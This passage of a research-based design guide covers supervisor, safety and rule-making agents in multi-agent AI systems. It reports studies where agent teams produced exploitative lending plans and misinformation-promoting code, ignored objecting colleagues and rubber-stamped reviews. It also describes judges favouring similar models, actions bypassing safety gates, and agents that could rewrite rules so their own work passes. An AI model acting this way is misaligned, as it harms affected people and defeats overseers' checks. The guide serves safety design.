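so that zero means no more shared failure than expected. They also measured how similar the models' open-ended writing was in structure, using a compression program that finds patterns common to two texts. The pairs with the most similar writing had an average $\kappa$ of 0.167, and the pairs with the least similar writing had 0.086. Choosing models that write differently may therefore help, but even the least similar pairs shared more failures than expected. The study tested models answering questions without tools, so the figures may differ for agents that can look things up.

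### Favouring familiar answers

An AI judge can be too generous to models that share its errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and Llama scored 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark the wrong answer as correct, even if it has no preference for familiar writing.

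Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to measure models' favouritism towards their own answers separately from the quality of those answers. They paired answers with nearly equal quality scores and tested whether each of 20 models chose its own answer more often than its general preferences would predict. More capable models were not reliably less biased, and some were more biased. Having the judge compare answers on one dimension at a time reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average, which is another reason to use a rubric. The quality scores came from two other models that agreed only moderately, so some paired answers may not have been equal in quality.

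Tanveer's same-model reviewer made the opposite mistake and rejected many of its own correct answers. Choosing between two answers is a different task from looking for faults in one, so self-preference may not carry over. It is a more direct concern when a supervisor chooses between several workers' results, especially if one worker runs on the supervisor's model.

### Fresh context, another model and independent evidence

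A fresh context keeps the supervisor from treating the work as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches and rate their correctness. The chance that a working patch was rated higher than a faulty one was 0.99 when the model saw the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response. The bias came from the patch appearing as the model's own earlier output, and telling the model that it had written the patch did not cause the bias by itself. Giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably help.

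*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller benefit. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had the model that wrote the originals look for them. The F1 score was 28.6 in a fresh session and 27.1 in the original one, not a significant difference. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7. The results may differ from those of Khullar and colleagues because the model had not made the planted errors, so any bias toward its own work would have had less effect. Finding a particular error is also harder than rating a whole patch, and a fresh context doesn't make a model more capable.

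A different model can find errors that the first one misses. Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), added OpenAI and Google models as reviewers of the same documents, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The follow-up excludes one set of same-session reviews because Song could not confirm that the records were unedited model output.

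With independent evidence, the supervisor can check the work against something the worker didn't write. For the price researcher, this means opening the dealers' pages instead of reading the researcher's notes on them. Banu notes that a check based on tools or formal logic need not fail the way a language model does. But separately written software can still share faults. Banu cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance.

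Independent evidence is the best of the three to start with. A fresh context adds little overhead and should be standard. A different model is worth the extra expense if it can do the task itself and the designer has tested it on errors that the system's own workers make.

The supervisor shouldn't see the worker's account of why the work is correct, and if there are two supervisors, neither should see the other's verdict before giving its own. Song describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers who could see previous conclusions simply agreed with them.

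### When the supervisor becomes a bottleneck

A supervisor can hold up a team even if its judgements are good, as Cursor's integrator did when hundreds of workers had to wait for it. If $w$ workers each take $t$ minutes per subtask and a review takes $m$ minutes, one supervisor can keep up only if

$$wm \le t$$

The earlier job, with twelve independent ten-minute subtasks and four workers, took 55 minutes without reviews. If each review takes three minutes, the supervisor needs 12 minutes for every group of four results, but a new group arrives every ten minutes. The job now takes 71 minutes, even if the workers continue without waiting and the supervisor approves everything. A second supervisor would reduce this to 61 minutes. Using tests to reject obvious failures, or reviewing only a sample of low-risk results, would also shorten the queue.

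A supervisor can also waste money without delaying anyone much. Tanveer's weakest reviewer changed none of the 100 final answers but doubled token use. In the mathematics experiment by Yang, Thakur and colleagues, a reviewer that often withheld approval made the team worse at recovering from wrong answers.

The need for a supervisor can also change with the model. When Anthropic moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the generator could do more of the work reliably alone. The evaluator became "unnecessary overhead" for those parts but still helped with the harder ones. Anthropic recommends removing one component at a time after a model upgrade and comparing the results. The comparison needs enough runs to include rare faults. If one run in 50 has a serious fault, there is about a two-thirds chance that 20 runs will include none.

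## Setting up safety agents

A safety agent checks whether anyone should do the work at all, which is separate from the quality supervisor's check that the work meets the request. Suppose a worker on the invoice button wants to copy the shop's customer records to a test server to try the new page on real invoices. This would improve the tests, so a quality supervisor has no reason to object. A safety agent should refuse, because the test server is less secure and made-up invoices would be good enough.

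A designer could instead put both questions in the worker's own prompt. *SafePro* (2026), which tested agents on professional tasks, found that adding a safety instruction to the agent's prompt lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 percent. One possible reason is that the safety instruction conflicts with the instructions to finish the job. Teams that had no separate safety agent provide better evidence for the role.

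### Teams that behave worse than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model across 12 tasks. Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, each modelled on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. In one, a bank wants more profit from its loans and mentions that its most profitable customers include poorer households and minority communities, who often refinance or pay late fees. In the teams, specialised agents, such as a research director and a web search intern, discussed each request by email, and a communications director wrote the proposal. Several models then scored the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, using Anthropic's published constitution for Claude as the ethical standard.

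In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a software project among coding agents. One project was a news recommender meant to attract views without spreading misinformation. The other was a system for deciding, on a limited budget, which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on average. They refused more often, and a refusal earns close to full marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers excluded refusals. In one run of the loan task, a single agent declined to target vulnerable customers and proposed financial education instead, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team proposed finding low-income customers by postcode,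 selling them loans designed for refinancing, and preparing documents to satisfy regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

Shen and colleagues identify two main causes from the transcripts. The first is that when a task is divided, any constraint the planner doesn't write into each brief tends to get lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but an agent that had to produce financial projections did so without raising any. In one run of the news task, one agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that moved likely misinformation up the ranking. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20 percent for a single agent.

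The second cause is that objections had little effect. When some consultants objected or refused to take part, the others ignored their emails, stopped writing to them and carried on. When an agent works alone, its refusal ends the task, but in a team it only removes one contributor. Other agents added caveats to an unethical plan instead of opposing it. The coders needed one another's approval, but reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved. One reviewer, which had written a more balanced algorithm itself, approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

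Reorganising the team did little to change this. Across 90 sampled consultancies, team structure mattered much less than how many agents had prompts telling them to ignore ethics.

### How far the results generalise

These tasks are constructed dilemmas. In the software projects, no solution can fully meet both goals, so the study measures how teams make trade-offs, not how often they cause harm in ordinary work.

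Models also graded the consultancy proposals. As a check, people rated 74 of them without knowing which came from teams, and the teams' proposals again scored lower (0.38 compared with 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1). However, the raters were crowdworkers, not ethics experts, and only one person rated each proposal.

The gap also varies between models. With Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the 0-to-1 scale in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.142 in the news task. Sonnet 4 had large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. The two OpenAI models had no consistent gap. Single agents on GPT-4.1 also scored low for ethics, and teams on GPT-5-mini often formatted their emails incorrectly. Designers therefore have to measure the gap for their particular model and task.

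### Why review did not close the gap

Shen and colleagues say in their introduction that simple review did not close the gap, but they report no results for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same authors, does report results. It reused the two software tasks with five Claude models, in teams of one project manager and eight coders.

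The sepsis system has to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and sending a patient home costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the system has to treat at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The system can't meet both goals, so the agents have to decide which one to give up.

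The teams' systems caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' systems did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

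The table shows how the remedies did in the sepsis task.

| Remedy | How it worked | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A dedicated reviewer, another coder or the project manager had to approve each subtask | Did not close it |
| Safety review | The same, but with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system | Did not close it |
| Shared responsibility | Every coder had to fix any safety problem it saw, in any part of the code | Did not close it |
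| Escalation | Coders had to report safety concerns to the project manager, who decided what to do | Did not close it |
| Group chat | All nine agents could post to one channel | Narrowed it with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| Safety document | The project manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work | Narrowed it slightly and inconsistently |
| Safety lead | One coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file | Worked well with three models, unevenly with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 |
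| Document and lead | Both of the above | Closed it reliably |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams. Across the five models, the single agents' advantage was 24.1 percentage points, but only 3.9 once the analysis took these behaviours into account. The behaviours therefore account for

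$$\frac{0.241 - 0.039}{0.241} \approx 84\%$$

of the advantage. This figure may be too high, because the model that read the transcripts already knew how each run had ended. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but it may still have looked harder for failures in the bad runs. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Still, diffusion of responsibility may explain why review failed. A reviewer approves one piece of code at a time, while a missed patient shows up only when someone runs the whole system on real data. Even reviewers told to think about the whole system could only request changes to the piece they were reviewing. Escalation depends on a coder noticing the harm first. The safety lead had to look at the whole system and could fix what it found.

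The document seems to work differently. Its benefit hardly changed when the analysis included testing, noticing and fixing (from 15.2 to 14.4 points), so it probably just made the coders more cautious. More caution isn't always better, since a system that treats every patient catches every case at $4,000 each. Srinivasan and colleagues reasonably use the single agent's choice as their target, but that choice may not be right for a hospital.

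They also tried a similar role in the consultancy tasks, an ethics lead that was outside the normal chain of delegation and had explicit authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, adding this role alone raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

### What the safety agent sees

A safety agent needs to see the original request and the combined result, because both studies found harm that was hard to detect from a single subtask. How much else it should see depends on the harm. The table uses the earlier example of the worker that wants to copy customer records to the test server.

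| The safety agent sees | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| The command alone | The command copies data between two of the shop's own servers, which is routine |
| The command and the goal | The job is a download button, which doesn't need real records |
| The worker's whole history | The worker got the idea from a note in a file that a customer uploaded |
| Every agent's history | Another worker opened the test server to the internet an hour ago |

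*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a monitor that scores each message by itself and a guardian agent that also reads everything the sender has written before. Neither is enough for the case in the last row of the table, where the danger comes from two agents' actions together. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a policy gate for such cases that tracks how one agent's actions depend on another's.

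A longer history uses more tokens and gives the safety agent more text written by the agents it is checking. Like a quality supervisor, it should therefore see those agents' actions but not their arguments for them.

### When it acts and what it can do

The safety agent can require, when it checks the plan, that each brief for the invoice work includes the rule against using real customer records. Only a check before each risky action can prevent irreversible harm, such as that from a payment or a deletion. Actions that only read harmless files can usually go ahead without a check. The last check, before release, covers the whole system, which is where the review in the sepsis task fell short.

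**Advice** is the weakest power because the other agents can ignore it, as the consultants did. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studied a main agent that consults subagents, in cases where at least one subagent gave an unsafe answer. The main agent adopted the unsafe answer in 63.8 percent of tasks when it made no independent check and in 34.9 percent when it made one.

Advice can work better when the agent has a chance to revise its plan. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), giving an agent feedback on its proposed tool calls and helping it revise its plan reduced the share of unsafe calls from 10.6 to 7.1 percent. Task completion stayed between 34 and 38 percent. None of the 31 revision attempts led to a different unsafe call, but about two-thirds of the unsafe calls still went through.

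A safety agent's normal power should be **a veto**, which blocks one action and lets the rest of the work continue. Software has to enforce the veto, so that no action runs if the other agents stop writing to the safety agent. *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents, puts its strictest safety checks ahead of the ordinary rules, so that a broad permission in those rules can't override them.

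**A halt** stops the whole team. It suits cases where blocking one action isn't enough, such as when a worker has already published a password. A false alarm also stops everyone, so a human should decide when to restart.

**Repair** is the power with the best evidence, but it conflicts with the principle that no agent should judge its own work. The safety lead in the sepsis task was also a coder and could rewrite any file. A designer can split this job between two agents. A safety lead inside the team tests and repairs the complete system, and a separate safety agent decides whether the result is acceptable. The planning agent cannot instruct or replace the separate safety agent. Neither study tested this full arrangement, so the case for the separate safety agent rests on argument.

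### A model as judge or a policy gate

The safety agent is a model, so it can recognise that a postcode may stand in for race, or that a download button doesn't need real records. It can also misread a case, give different verdicts on the same case, or follow instructions hidden in the text it is judging. It may also share the worker's blind spots.

A policy gate gives the same verdict every time, so it is the better choice whenever someone can state the rule exactly, such as a limit on refunds. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) makes this its main advice and calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. Exact gates can also make agents more successful at their tasks. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small checks on tool calls and database state did so by blocking actions that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish.

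Gates have three main weaknesses:

- They only check the actions that reach them. A gate on tool calls may never see what a script does after a worker writes and runs it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths through which an agent can act, and compare a gate's log with the operating system's own record to find out which actions bypassed it. An auditor should run a test of this kind, because a gate's own log can't show what it missed.

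- They depend on the facts they receive. *VeriGuard* (2025) checks its policy code with formal verification, but a language model still fills in the values that the code uses. *ActGov* (2026) limits the model to extracting particular facts, such as where a value came from, and leaves the decision to the rules. Where possible, though, the gate should take facts from records the agents can't edit. For example, it can read the customer's identity from the login session.

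- They handle meaning badly. A list of suspicious words or commands also matches a lot of harmless work, which produces false alarms.

### Detection and false alarms

*StepShield* (2026) compared guards on a test set in which 8.1 percent of the cases involved rogue behaviour. A model acting as judge caught 95.4 percent of these and raised false alarms on 5.6 percent of the harmless cases. A guard based on fixed patterns caught 86 percent but raised false alarms on 78 percent. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors, a more careful kind of software, that catch most attacks but still go off in 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

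As with a quality supervisor's rejections, a larger share of a guard's alarms is mistaken when real faults are rare. If a guard catches a share $r$ of harmful cases and flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, and a share $b$ of all cases are harmful, then the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

In the test set, where 8.1 percent of cases are harmful, 60 percent of the model judge's alarms are correct, compared with 9 percent of the pattern-based guard's. *StepShield* calls 8.1 percent a realistic rate, but a company would hope for far fewer rogue agents. If 1 percent of cases are harmful, only about 15 percent of the model judge's alarms are correct. If one case in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are correct, and anyone who reviews them will soon start approving everything.

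*Jev-Guard* (2026) compared an execution gate, which follows an editable tree of policies, with a model judge. The comparison was inconclusive on safety because neither let any violations through, and the agent had none without a guard either. The gate took 1.33 seconds of review per normal task, compared with 4.80 for the judge. The agent completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the gate and 57 with the judge, a difference that could easily be chance. The gate refused 25 actions in these tasks and the judge refused three, but nobody had established which refusals were mistaken.

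If the judge gives a probability that an action is harmful, the designer also has to choose the level at which it refuses. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines such a threshold with software checks and a chance for the agent to revise. A simple way to set the threshold is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Refusing is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

where $p$ is the probability of harm, $C$ is the cost of refusing a harmless action and $H$ is the cost of allowing a harmful one. If a needless refusal costs $20 in delay and a leak costs $2,000, the safety agent should refuse above a probability of about 1 percent. This only works if the model's probabilities are accurate, which the designer has to test on cases with known answers.

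Most systems will need both kinds of guard. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), actions pass through three layers, and a model judges only the actions that the first two leave undecided. For the shop, the gate would block any command that sends customer records outside the main database, and allow workers to edit their own copies of the code. The safety agent would decide the remaining cases, such as a new page that might reveal too much about a customer.

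### Who hears appeals

Some refusals will be wrong, so the worker needs a way to contest them. Giving a reason for each refusal makes many appeals unnecessary. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine that takes an agent's earlier actions into account, tells the agent which value in a blocked call failed which condition. A worker that learns it can't use real invoices can generate fictional ones and continue.

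The planning agent shouldn't decide appeals, because its job is to get the work finished. In the sepsis task, sending safety concerns to the project manager didn't close the gap. The worker also shouldn't be able to keep resubmitting the same action to the same judge. If a judge misses 4.6 percent of harmful actions (it catches 95.4 percent) and each verdict is independent, a harmful action has about a 38 percent chance of getting through in ten attempts. Real verdicts on the same action are likely to be similar, so the true figure is probably lower. One resubmission is still enough, and it should be allowed only if the worker has changed the action or has new evidence.

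A person should decide any appeal over a blocked action that is irreversible or involves customers' data. For less serious cases, a second safety agent can decide without seeing the first verdict. The action stays blocked until there is a decision. The system should also log every appeal and its outcome, because a rule probably needs rewriting if appeals keep overturning its blocks.

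## Setting up agents that write the rules

When appeals keep overturning a safety agent's blocks, a legislative agent can use the record of those cases to draft a better rule. Any capable model can write a plausible rule in seconds, so the designer's harder decisions are which rules agents may change and who or what must approve a change.

### Why rule-making is a separate job

An agent that writes the rules for its own work can loosen them so that the work passes. Suppose every page showing customer records needs an ownership test, and the worker on the invoice button can amend that rule. If the test fails, narrowing the rule would be quicker than fixing the page. A safety agent that can amend rules could change one to fit a verdict it had already given, and nobody could then check the verdict against the rule.

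*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* uses the term "logic monopoly" for an agent that plans, carries out and evaluates its own actions. Its successor, *AgentCity*, applies the term to a society of agents whose workings no human can see. The proposed remedy has three branches. Agents write rules as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a public ledger that no single party controls). Ordinary software carries out the contracts. Humans judge disputes, and every agent has a human owner who bears the penalties for its conduct.

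The separation is incomplete because the agents that vote on a task's budget, deadline and quality threshold can later bid to do that task, which gives them a reason to vote for generous terms. A designer can avoid this conflict of interest by giving the legislative agent no other work.

### Rules that humans reserve

AgentCity's contracts have three tiers. Humans write the first two. The first sets out the system's purpose, its hard limits and what each kind of agent may do, and the second contains the procedures for making rules, doing the work and settling disputes. Agents write only the third tier, which covers particular tasks. Each third-tier contract divides a task into parts with budgets and deadlines, so much of what AgentCity calls legislation is closer to a planning agent's job.

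The shop could divide its rules in a similar way.

| Only humans can change | Agents can change |
|---|---|
| Who can release code | The order of subtasks |
| Which customer data agents can read | The format of handoffs |
| The scores and thresholds for judging agents | Token budgets, up to a ceiling |
| The powers of the safety agent | Extra tests for a type of page |
| The procedure for changing rules | How long reviewers have to respond |

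Only humans should be able to change a rule if the change could widen what agents can do or make it easier for their work to pass. Humans should also control the procedure for changing rules, because an agent that controlled it could first rewrite it and then remove every other restriction. For some safety rules, it is enough to let agents add tests and let only humans remove them. Agents' additions still need a limit, since an agent could add so many tests that nothing gets released.

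### AgentCity's six stages

AgentCity's working agents, called producers, can all propose rules and vote on them. A proposal goes through six stages:

1. **Proposal.** A producer describes in plain language how to divide a task. At least five agents must sponsor the proposal.
2. **Deliberation.** The agents receive performance data and take a straw poll. They then debate for up to three rounds, in random order and with stated reasons. Minority proposals stay on the ballot.
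3. **Vote.** Each agent ranks all the proposals. The vote counts only if 60 percent of agents take part. A proposal that fails for lack of turnout can return once, with a substantial amendment.
4. **Compliance check.** Software checks the winner's budget, the skills it requires, the separation between branches and the consistency of its dependencies.
5. **Codification.** An agent enters the approved terms into a contract template, without changing the template's logic.
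6. **Deployment.** Software compares the contract with the approved proposal, value by value, and rejects any mismatch. If a part of the task is still too large for one agent, the process starts again for that part.

Four clerk agents run this process. The Registrar records which human owns each agent, the Speaker runs the debate, the Regulator supplies the evidence, and the Codifier fills in the template. Clerks can't propose rules, vote, or put up the deposits that producers can lose for misconduct.

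They still have influence, because software can catch a Codifier that alters a budget but can't easily tell whether the Regulator chose misleading evidence. The paper also claims that the compliance check makes unconstitutional legislation "impossible", but the check is narrower than that. A contract to send advertising to customers who have opted out could pass if it had a sound budget, suitable workers and consistent dependencies.

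### Ranked votes and voting blocs

AgentCity counts votes by Copeland's method, which compares proposals two at a time and chooses the one that wins the most comparisons. For example, if nine agents vote on whether reviewers should have one, four or 24 hours to respond, the method compares one hour with four, one with 24, and four with 24. If proposals tie, the one whose worst defeat was smallest wins.

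| Agents | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| 3 | 24 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 2 | 4 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour |

If the agents could name only a first choice, one hour would win with four votes, although five of the nine agents rank it last. Under Copeland's method, four hours wins because it beats one hour five to four and 24 hours six to three.

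Ranked voting doesn't stop a bloc from winning when turnout is low. If only the minimum 120 of 200 agents vote, 61 of them can win every contest, so just over 30 percent of all agents could approve anything that passes the compliance check. Each agent also has its own vote, so an owner who pays the deposit for several agents gets several votes.

To find blocs, AgentCity measures how similar each pair of agents' rankings are, using Kendall's tau:

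$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{m(m-1)/2}$$

Here $m$ is the number of proposals, $C$ is the number of pairs of proposals that the two agents rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1. A second measure, the Jaccard overlap, is the number of proposals in both agents' top choices divided by the number in either agent's top choices. The system flags pairs of agents that score above a threshold, and delays a proposal if a suspected bloc holds a critical share of the votes.

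The paper predicts that five agents with identical rankings will be detected almost every time, even with only five proposals on the ballot. But five proposals allow only 120 different rankings. If 100 agents voted independently and at random, about 41 of their 4,950 pairs would match exactly by chance. Twenty proposals would make chance matches very rare, but honest agents on the same model may still rank the proposals alike because they reason alike. A real bloc can also avoid exact matches by agreeing on its first choice and shuffling the rest. The paper acknowledges that small blocs, or blocs that coordinate only on important votes, may escape detection.

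*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) studied how models vote when they make laws together. Groups of agents were given four dilemmas about AI regulation. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, justified it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning law earned its author 10 points, and a tie earned 5. Some groups had five agents running the same model, and others had ten agents, each running a different open model.

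In the mixed groups, models voted for themselves in 3 to 44 percent of rounds. In the same-model groups, Llama 2 did so in 87 percent and Qwen3 in 74 percent. Agents returned a vote to an earlier supporter 45 percent of the time in same-model groups and 16 percent in mixed ones. Hota and Jokinen attribute such differences to the mix of models, but the same-model groups had five agents and the mixed groups had ten. An agent voting at random would return a vote 20 percent of the time in a group of five and 10 percent in a group of ten. They also found that endorsements were denser in same-model groups (0.25 compared with 0.11), but one vote per agent produces those densities in groups of five and ten.

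Winning is also weak evidence that a law is good. In 120 mixed rounds, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 times, Llama 2 won 16 times, and Llama 2's successor, Llama 3, won once; 30 rounds had no winner. A company that owns all its agents can better test a draft rule by running it on past cases to see what it would have changed.

### What AgentCity has not yet tested

The April 2026 version of *AgentCity* contains 25 pre-registered hypotheses but no results. The main planned experiment would run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four arrangements, ten times each. A pilot with five agents and simulated contracts showed only that the set-up was workable, and the paper leaves much of the testing against attacks to a companion paper. The planned comparison between rules in prompts and rules in contracts would be useful even to designers who have no interest in blockchains.

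The planned test of bloc detection looks too small. With ten runs, the result would meet the paper's threshold for significance only if the bloc were detected in every run. If the true detection rate were 80 percent, this would happen only 11 percent of the time, although the paper gives the chance as 55 percent. The bloc in this test also submits identical rankings, which makes it as easy to detect as possible.

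Both authors work at the NetX Foundation. One of them wrote the predecessor paper, which proposes an agent economy on NetX's own platform with a token called NETX, so the foundation has an interest in the idea succeeding. That paper states that it has not been peer reviewed, and its case study of cross-border payments is a design rather than a trial.

*AgentCity* states that its design assumes trustworthy clerks and good faith from most human owners. The experiment replaces the human judges with a fixed set of decision rules, which will make them look more consistent than real people. The paper also cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which voters can manipulate any deterministic voting method that isn't a dictatorship once there are three or more options, and it claims only to make manipulation expensive. If the human judges and most of the agents turn hostile together, the design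 has no defence.

### Whether models write better rules than people

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, searched for good rules by trial and error. Six agents in two teams gathered wood, stone and gems on a small grid for 40 turns. Every ten turns, the game eliminated the agent that had contributed least. The score for each run was

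$$S = \max(0,\ 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

where $P$ is the share of the teams' projects completed, $V$ the share of agents that survived and $C$ the amount of attacking and stealing. A model revised the rules, tried each new set in two runs, and built on the sets that scored best. Three separate populations of rule sets exchanged their best members every five rounds, which helped to keep the search from getting stuck.

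| Rules | Score | Projects completed | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| One attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The best possible score was 0.6, because four of the six agents always had to go. The most valuable evolved rule required agents to immediately deposit any resource their team needed. An agent instructed to be honest would announce where it had found the wood it was carrying instead of depositing it.

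The comparison with humans is weak, though. The human-written rules were general principles, not an attempt to write good rules for this game. Claude wrote its rules in one attempt, and Kumar and colleagues say it knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without mentioning the score. The model that revised the evolved rules saw the score after every trial. Kumar and colleagues then used the same score to judge the result, and two of the ten runs they report for the evolved rules came from the search itself. The experiment is evidence that specific rules work better than vague ones and that repeated testing works better than a single draft, but it doesn't show that models write better rules than people.

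Not every search succeeded. The best scores from five searches ranged from 0.255 to 0.577, and the lowest was hardly better than the score for the general principles.

*MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides rule-writing among four agents. The task is to mark private information in documents. One agent applies the current rules, and software compares its output with human labels. A second agent studies the errors and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule. A third drafts new rules, and a fourth edits old ones. Software keeps a change only if accuracy improves on the same batch of eight documents. This division is sensible because the agents that draft rules don't decide whether to adopt them.

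The table gives F1 scores with the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B. GEPA and MIPRO are existing methods that use a model to improve a prompt, but they don't keep the prompt as a list of separate rules.

| Method | Legal | Finance | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 67.3 | 45.5 | 26.7 |
| GEPA | 50.1 | 28.8 | 16.8 |
| MIPRO | 44.3 | 26.8 | 20.6 |
| Best ready-made tagger | 57.3 | 44.7 | 12.0 |

MAC beat both prompt methods in eight of nine combinations of model size and subject. When a 3B model was tested on calling software tools, MAC raised its accuracy from 82 to 87.5 percent, compared with 86 percent for GEPA. But each subject had only 16 test documents, and the scores seem unstable. Another table in the paper lists a score of 16.2 for what appears to be the same healthcare set-up, which would erase MAC's lead there. The main comparisons also leave out rules written by a human expert and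 a single agent doing all four jobs, so they can't show whether dividing the work helped.

### Rules that serve the metric

A search for rules selects whichever ones raise the score. The evolved rule against attacking in the grid game ends with the reason "Minimizing conflict protects score." If attacking had raised the score, the same search would presumably have produced a rule in favor of it. In MAC, one learned rule marks subtypes of heart failure as private but leaves general medical conditions unmarked. This distinction may fit the labels better than it fits any sensible idea of privacy. Thareja and colleagues warn that a poor metric can produce rules that raise the score without improving the work.

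A follow-up to the grid experiment shows how much the choice of score matters. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for two opposing factions, Blue and Red, of three agents each. In every round, agents could contribute to a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally among all six. They could also pay to punish others. Blue began with cooperative rules and Red with rules for free-riding.

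When each faction's rules evolved to raise its own score, Blue's score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 over 30 generations and Red's from 0.177 to 0.782. Both ended close to 0.8, the maximum possible in this game under the paper's formula. Results were similar with multipliers from 1.2 to 3. When the researchers instead rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score, Red held Blue to about 0.2. The absolute values need caution because Red's reported score in that run, 0.823, exceeds the formula's maximum. The main results also come from single runs.

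In a version of the grid game, the first scoring method based each faction's score only on its own progress. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.088), and Red learned to build instead of attack. A designer who wants to test draft rules against an attacker therefore has to reward the attacker for doing damage. The attacker should also have good information. When Red could observe all six agents and Blue only its own three, Red finished 0.415 points ahead.

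### Rule growth and contradictions

Rule sets tend to grow because every incident is a reason to add a rule, but few are a reason to delete one. In MAC, the agent that chose whether to add, edit or remove rules was biased towards adding them when it ran on the smallest model. In the grid game, the average number of rules for a purely hostile Red grew from 5.6 in the first five generations to 8.6 in the last five, while Red's success fell from 0.716 to 0.508. Some of the new rules were instructions to do productive work that Red's objective didn't reward. Kumar and colleagues had tested each rule set in only two games. With five games per set, Red stayed effective for all 30 generations, so testing each draft more seems to reduce this drift.

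More rules also create more chances of contradiction. A set of $n$ rules has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that could conflict, so 12 rules have 66 pairs and 48 rules have 1,128. At the shop, one rule might require ownership tests to run on the live billing database while another bans real customer records from tests. Both rules are reasonable, but a worker can't follow both. AgentCity's compliance check compares a new contract with the constitution, but none of its four criteria compares the contract with the other task rules in force.

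The evolved rules in the first grid experiment had a strict order of priority, so it was always clear which one an agent should follow. Such an order resolves conflicts between rules without revealing them, and a rule that is always overridden has no effect. It is safer for software to report every case in which two rules gave different instructions, and for a human to decide which rule to change.

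### Human approval and expiry dates

Suppose the legislative agent responds to the invoice fault with a rule that every page mentioning a customer needs an ownership test. The shop tests the draft on its last 200 changes. The rule catches the invoice page, but it also stops 30 help pages that display no records. The agent narrows the rule to pages that display stored customer records. The shop then tests the new wording on changes the agent hasn't seen, because a drafter can fit a rule too closely to its examples.

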